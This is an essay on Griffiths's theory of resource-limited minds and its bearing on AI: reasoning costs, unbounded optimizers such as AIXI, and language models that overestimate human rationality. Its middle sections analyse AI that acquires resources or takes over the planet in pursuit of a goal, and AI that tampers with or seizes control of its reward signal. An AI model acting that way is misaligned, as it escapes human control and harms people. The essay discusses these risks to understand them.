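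This argument counts against a claim Griffiths made in his 2019 Edge talk, that adding data and computation would not necessarily produce the generality of human intelligence. He thought AI would need something more like our ability to manage limited resources. The argument is consistent with his account of the three limits, which allows for superhuman machines.

Griffiths's example was Garry Kasparov's match against IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. Kasparov used about as much energy as a light bulb and considered perhaps three moves a second, compared with Griffiths's figure of about 100,000 for Deep Blue. Griffiths repeated that figure in 2026, but IBM's was about 200 million positions a second, 2,000 times as high.

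The physicist Neil Gershenfeld objected at Edge that "three moves" is misleading because it greatly underestimates how much computing Kasparov did. Each time Kasparov considered a move, his brain updated a huge number of features at once, which is far more work than a chess program does to generate one move. This objection doesn't affect the comparison of energy or the narrower point that people search far fewer positions.

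### The record of 2026

In the 2019 talk, Griffiths said that people were still smarter than machines and that humans were the only system able to do so many different things. Game-playing programs failed when they had to form an abstract goal, such as fetching a key for a door that would appear two screens later.

ARC-AGI-3, a test set in unfamiliar game-like environments, requires much the same ability, because players get no instructions and have to discover the goal. When the test appeared in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1 percent, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3*. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 percent, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. That run used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard one. Even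 the lower score shows that machines can now often find goals for themselves.

Griffiths also told SuperDataScience in early 2026 that language models had not yet produced anything we would recognize as a breakthrough. He suspected that learning to produce probable text made them too conservative. In May, according to The Decoder, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points. Understanding AI reported that in November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

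These results showed machines doing things he had doubted they could do, but they fit his view that machines would succeed in different ways from people. On Mindscape he called current AI "jagged", meaning it can solve one problem and fail at a very similar one. For example, he and colleagues had found that GPT-4 counted the letters in a string more accurately when there were 30 than when there were 29, because 30 appears more often online. Newer models often avoid such mistakes by writing a short program to check the answer, but they are still uneven on harder work. Epoch AI, a research group, reported in November 2026 that none of six recent models met the standard it expects of its own staff on any task it tested.

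In his 2026 book *The Laws of Thought*, Griffiths combines three kinds of mathematics. He explained on Mindscape that logic and probability describe good solutions to the problems minds face, while neural networks show how a physical system can approximate those solutions. Since many approximations are possible, he sees a choice between letting AI become less like us and giving it more human biases. Human biases could make machines easier to understand and reduce the data they need, but would also make them less likely to find solutions that people would miss.

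Banerjee (2025), in *When Planes Fly Better than Birds*, gives another reason for caution about the comparison with flight: intelligence is closely tied to goals and values, and we want AI to be safe and understandable as well as effective. A machine could follow every law Griffiths hopes to find and still have the wrong goals.

### How long should a machine think?

AI systems have limits on computation, as humans do, although Griffiths told SuperDataScience that they are not subject to any of the human constraints. Many language models now reason step by step before they answer. Every token they write takes time, electricity and money, so the problem of when to stop thinking applies to them as well as to people.

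Language models sometimes reason for longer than a problem requires. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that worked through 13 solutions to that sum. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), including Griffiths, tried to correct this in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*. They applied a principle from the study of human thinking, rewarding models for reasoning that improved the answer and penalizing unnecessary length. The three models they trained wrote 20 to 37 percent fewer tokens with no loss of performance.

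De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025) compared people and models directly in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*. Models generated more tokens before answering the problems that took people longer, and the same pattern held across types of task. Developers had trained the models to get answers right, not to match human timing. This is good evidence that the structure of a problem affects both kinds of mind, although the number of tokens is only a rough measure of how much computing a model does.

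Human and machine minds differ because a machine's owner can pay for more computation. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Live Science, about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. That is about 880,000 hours of work in total, close to the million hours that Griffiths gives as the upper limit for a human life.

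## Does limited computing power undermine the picture of AI as an unbounded optimizer?

An unbounded optimizer is an idealized agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility, however much computation that needs. Warnings about advanced AI often describe such an agent, and no real machine can be one. The warnings can still hold, because a machine does not have to be a perfect optimizer to be far better than people at achieving its objectives. Limited computation matters more for a problem that Griffiths stressed, which is that AI has to understand people, whose computing power is also limited.

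### Two programs nobody can run

In 1950, the mathematician Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfect chess. It would follow every possible sequence of moves to the end of the game, then choose the move with the best guaranteed result. The search would finish eventually, because a game ends in a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. But Shannon estimated that a typical game could go about 10^120 different ways. A computer that checked a billion billion of them every second would need more than 10^94 years.

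AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, extends this idea from chess to any environment. It receives observations and rewards, and it starts out knowing nothing about the world. Slightly simplified, Hutter's rule is:

best plan = argmax over *p* of Σ 2^(−*ℓ*(*q*)) × *R*(*p*, *q*)

The plan *p* specifies what the agent does after anything it might observe. The sum covers every computer program *q* that could have produced the agent's observations so far, so each program is a theory of how the world works. *R*(*p*, *q*) is the total reward the plan would earn if that theory were true, and *ℓ*(*q*) is the program's length in bits. Shorter programs get more weight, so a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit program.

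Shannon's program could finish on a large enough computer, but AIXI could not. AIXI would have to consider infinitely many programs, and no general method can determine which of them will ever produce an output.

### The argument from finite computation

The case against worrying about unbounded optimizers goes like this:

1. Every physical mind has finite computing power.
2. Finding the action with the highest expected utility in the real world takes more computing power than any physical mind has.
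3. So no real AI is an unbounded optimizer.
4. Only an unbounded optimizer would be dangerous in the way that AI researchers fear.
5. So no real AI is dangerous in that way.

The reasoning is sound up to the conclusion that no real AI is an unbounded optimizer, which Russell and Griffiths both accept. A machine can play tic-tac-toe perfectly but not chess, even though we know the rules of chess and can see every piece. Acting optimally in the real world is harder still, because we often don't know the rules, much of what matters is hidden, and many other people are acting at the same time.

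Neither Russell nor Griffiths concluded that AI is therefore safe. That conclusion assumes that only an unbounded optimizer would be dangerous, and there is little reason to believe this.

### Dangerous without being perfect

Russell, who developed bounded optimality, considers the problem of controlling machines smarter than people "serious and difficult". He thinks the danger comes from extremely competent machines pursuing objectives whose solutions we turn out not to want. King Midas had this problem when he wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. A machine can be dangerous in this way if it is competent enough to carry out the wrong objective, even if it doesn't find the best possible way to do so.

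Humans control the future of gorillas even though they cannot calculate the best action, so a bounded mind can dominate others. Russell suggests asking, from a gorilla's point of view, whether its ancestors should have produced humans. He admits that the comparison with AI is inexact, because gorillas did not deliberately design us.

AlphaGo could not search every possible game of Go, yet it beat the world's best players. Griffiths thought the reasons for its opaque moves were beyond human cognitive capacities. A machine with limited computing power can therefore be too capable for people to understand, at least within one game.

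A planner with unlimited computation may still acquire money and power, even though, as Griffiths points out, it needs no subgoals. Money and power are typical subgoals, but acquiring them may also be part of the planner's best plan. Russell credits the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky with the example of a machine that takes over the planet to calculate as many digits of pi as possible.

Suppose the machine has ten years and one computer, and each computer produces one trillion digits a year. If it starts immediately, it will produce 10 trillion digits. If it spends the first year acquiring nine more computers, it will produce 90 trillion in the remaining nine years. A planner that compares ten-year plans will choose the second one without treating computers as a goal. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Steve Omohundro argued that machines with many different goals would seek resources because resources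 are useful for almost anything.

Computational limits could make a machine either less or more likely to seek resources. A machine that looks only one year ahead would compare one trillion digits with none and start calculating. But a machine with limited computing power can often make better decisions with more, while an agent with unlimited computing power has no such reason to want another processor. So knowing that a machine's computing power is finite isn't enough to predict whether it will seek resources. We also need to know how far ahead it plans and what its training has rewarded.

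### Why study impossible programs?

Alignment researchers who use unbounded models do so to find out whether they understand a problem at all, and they don't expect anyone to build one.

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe correctly argued that a person was hiding inside the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine. But he also argued that no machine could ever play chess, because each step in arithmetic follows necessarily from the last, while no particular chess move has to follow from the position. Shannon's program refutes this argument by showing how fixed rules can choose a move, even though nobody can run the program. After Shannon, it took another 47 years and new ideas, such as ignoring lines of play that cannot change the decision, before Deep Blue beat the world champion.

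Even when we know how to solve a problem with unlimited computing power, solving it in practice may therefore take decades more work. But if we couldn't solve it even with unlimited computing power, we can't solve it with less. Some alignment researchers have argued that this is where AI safety stands, because nobody knows how to write a program that would reliably do what we want, even on an impossibly large computer.

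The flaws of an exact model are also easier to discuss. When critics pointed out that AIXI would try to seize control of its reward signal, nobody could reply that Hutter had meant something else.

The same researchers admit that results about unbounded models may not apply to real machines. Nobody can run an unbounded program to catch mistakes, and assuming unlimited computation can remove the hard part of a problem. For example, suppose a machine wants to build a successor that will keep its goals. With unlimited computation, it could simulate the successor exactly and check what it would do. But the machine would have to be larger than its successor, so this solution fails in the case that matters most, when a machine builds something more capable than itself. Hutter's AIXI model has a similar gap. It separates the agent from the world, so it does not cover an agent that might damage its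 own hardware.

A result about AIXI is most useful when it doesn't depend on unlimited computation. For example, a finite machine could also learn to tamper with its rewards, because it only has to find one way to do so.

### What the limits do change

Real systems use approximations, and thinking takes them time and energy. They also make errors, often systematic ones, that an unbounded optimizer would not make.

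For example, an unbounded optimizer would buy the same jam whether it paid with a gift card or from a bank account, as long as it could keep any money left over. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) tested 12 language models, including OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, on choices between standard and premium products. Before each choice, they described the purchase to suggest either pleasure or practicality. Every model chose the premium product more often when the description suggested pleasure, and the average model chose it more than twice as often.

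Describing the purchase as a treat increased premium choices by 248 percent, but this may have given the models information about what the buyer wanted. The gift card is better evidence of inconsistency, and it increased premium choices by only 36 percent.

The models' choices depended systematically on price and quality. On average, doubling the premium product's relative price made them 15 percentage points less likely to choose it, and doubling its relative quality made them 44 points more likely to. Sun and colleagues tested a theory that predicts people care less about price and more about quality when they see a purchase as a pleasure. The models did not simply copy this human mistake, since only 26 percent of the combinations of model and description showed both changes.

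Larger models were not reliably more consistent, and neither were models that reasoned step by step. This suggests that some errors don't come from a shortage of computation. It also counts against the idea that machines become more like ideal agents as they improve. That did happen in chess, where early programs had odd habits and modern ones mostly make good moves, but it may not happen at the same rate in every task.

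### How to read a blunder

As Griffiths argued in 2017, a machine that helps people has to infer what they want from what they do. To do this, it needs a model of how people act, and if that model leaves out human limits, the machine will misjudge what they want.

Suppose you leave your queen where your opponent can take it for nothing. A perfectly rational player who wants to win would never do this. A machine programmed to treat you as perfectly rational must therefore infer that you want to lose, even if it previously assigned a 99.9 percent probability to your wanting to win.

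Psychologists often use a more forgiving model, in which people usually choose better options but sometimes choose worse ones:

P(option *j*) = e^(*U*ⱼ) / Σ e^(*U*ₖ)

*U*ⱼ is the utility of option *j* to the person, and the sum covers all the options. Suppose there are two moves, and keeping the queen is worth 4 points more than losing it to a player who wants to win, and 4 points less to a player who wants to lose. The first player will still lose the queen about 1.8 percent of the time, and the second will give it away about 98.2 percent of the time. The blunder is about 55 times as likely from someone who wants to lose, but the machine started with odds of 999 to 1 that you wanted to win, so it should still assign a probability of about 95 percent that you do.

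A resource-rational model could infer your wishes better by predicting when mistakes are likely. In chess, missing a trap six moves deep with ten seconds left is almost no evidence of what you want, while giving away a queen with an hour to think is stronger evidence.

Griffiths applied the same reasoning to a superintelligent machine that regards people as "cute little pets". It would have to recognize that we haven't cured cancer because we don't know how, not because we don't care. He compared this to watching his two small children do strange things and trying to work out what they want.

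However, a machine that understands people will not necessarily act in their interest, because knowing what people want and which mistakes they are likely to make also helps in manipulating them.

### Do language models expect too much of us?

Griffiths and his colleagues later found that language models make roughly the mistake he had warned about. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked five models to predict which of two gambles people would choose. They used 9,831 problems from an existing collection of human choices and compared the predictions with a simple rule: take the gamble with the higher average payout.

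When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with this rule, compared with only 0.48 for people's actual choices. Its predictions correlated moderately with those choices, at 0.61. When the researchers asked it to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its answers were less rational and closer to what people had done.

The rule measures only money, so departing from it is not always irrational. Someone who needs 50 dollars today may sensibly prefer a sure 50 to a gamble worth 55 on average. But the models' wrong predictions are still errors, because the task was to predict what people would do, whatever the reason.

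A second experiment tested the reverse inference. The models saw 47 choices between sets of candies and judged how strongly each choice showed that the person liked a particular candy. For instance, choosing it over two other candies together is stronger evidence than choosing it when nothing else is available. GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with people's rankings, which almost perfectly matched those of a model that treats the chooser as rational. When electric shocks replaced the candies, the correlation between GPT-4o and people fell to 0.87.

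So people also expect one another to be more rational than they are, as Griffiths had said in 2019. This could make the models' mistake hard to notice, because a model whose predictions match our assumptions about other people will seem to understand them. Liu and colleagues therefore distinguish matching what people expect of others from matching what people do, and suggest training separate models for each. They did not ask people to predict others' choices in the same gambles, so their study doesn't show whether people would have predicted those choices better than the models did.

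The models in that study date from 2024, and later work gives a mixed picture. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that models that reason before answering normally choose the largest expected gain unless instructed otherwise. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), models simulating people in business experiments made decisions closer to the optimum than real participants did. But Bini and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models become more human-like on questions about preferences, while often giving rational answers to questions about beliefs. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) also found that extended reasoning made models more like people in how they accumulate evidence and turn beliefs into choices.

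Overestimating how rational other people are can lose you a game. In one game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to half the average. If all the players are perfectly rational and expect the others to be, they all pick 0. Real people don't, so a good player has to judge how far others will think ahead. In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) had five models play against opponents described to match those in earlier human experiments. The students in one of those experiments had picked 27 on average. Four of the models averaged between 10 and 17, while a small Llama model averaged 42.

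HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* describes the models as often playing "too smart" and losing. That is misleading for this version of the game, where the target was half of 27, or 13.5, and the four models' averages were close to it. The description fits better when the target is two-thirds of the average. Audiences at game theory conferences picked about 19, making the target about 13, but the same four models averaged between 3 and 7. People seem to make a similar assumption about machines, since *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) reports that they expect language models to play rationally.

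Part of the cause may be how developers turn a text-predicting model into a useful assistant. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), including Griffiths, tested models on psychological experiments with 208,021 participants. The assistants predicted people's responses less well than the original models did. In the Qwen family, the gap grew from 0.02 standard deviations in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, but remained small. Binz and colleagues suggest that training for correct answers may overwrite human habits that the original model had learned.

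Developers can also train models to predict people more accurately. After learning from people's choices in experiments, the model Centaur predicted behavior on unfamiliar tasks better than before, by 0.28 standard deviations. Overestimating people therefore does not seem to be an unavoidable result of making models more capable.

Asking a model to reason for longer is not enough. In *Diversity Without Fidelity*, Andric (2026) had models play the parties negotiating over a regulation, where real people would sometimes compromise. When the models had no structured notes on the negotiation, 314 of 315 runs ended without agreement, including all 135 in which they used their built-in reasoning. Refusing to compromise may have been partly sensible, because an authority would settle anything left unresolved. But simple programs using textbook concession strategies reached agreement in most runs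 under the same rules.

### Goals as stand-ins

In the discussion after Griffiths's 2019 talk, the computer scientist Daniel Hillis explained why it is hard to tell a machine what we want instead of leaving it to guess. Hillis said he is bad at predicting what will make him happy, so he sets himself goals as stand-ins for happiness. He does the same when he gives a machine a goal, because he can't work out everything the machine might do and how he would feel about it.

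People also have limited computing power, so they can't think through every consequence of a goal they state. Someone who asks a machine for as many digits of pi as possible has probably not considered how pursuing that goal would affect the rest of the planet. The machine should treat the request as evidence of what the person wants and combine it with all its other information about people.

But limited computation cannot explain every difference between what people do and what is good for them. The political scientist Robert Axelrod objected that people eat too much sugar and fat even when they know it is unhealthy, and Griffiths agreed that his theory does not cover all such behavior. This makes it hard for a machine to judge whether an action is a mistake or reflects a real preference. A father who leaves his queen where his six-year-old can take it may want to lose, and someone who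 eats a second slice of cake may have understood the health risks and still wanted it.
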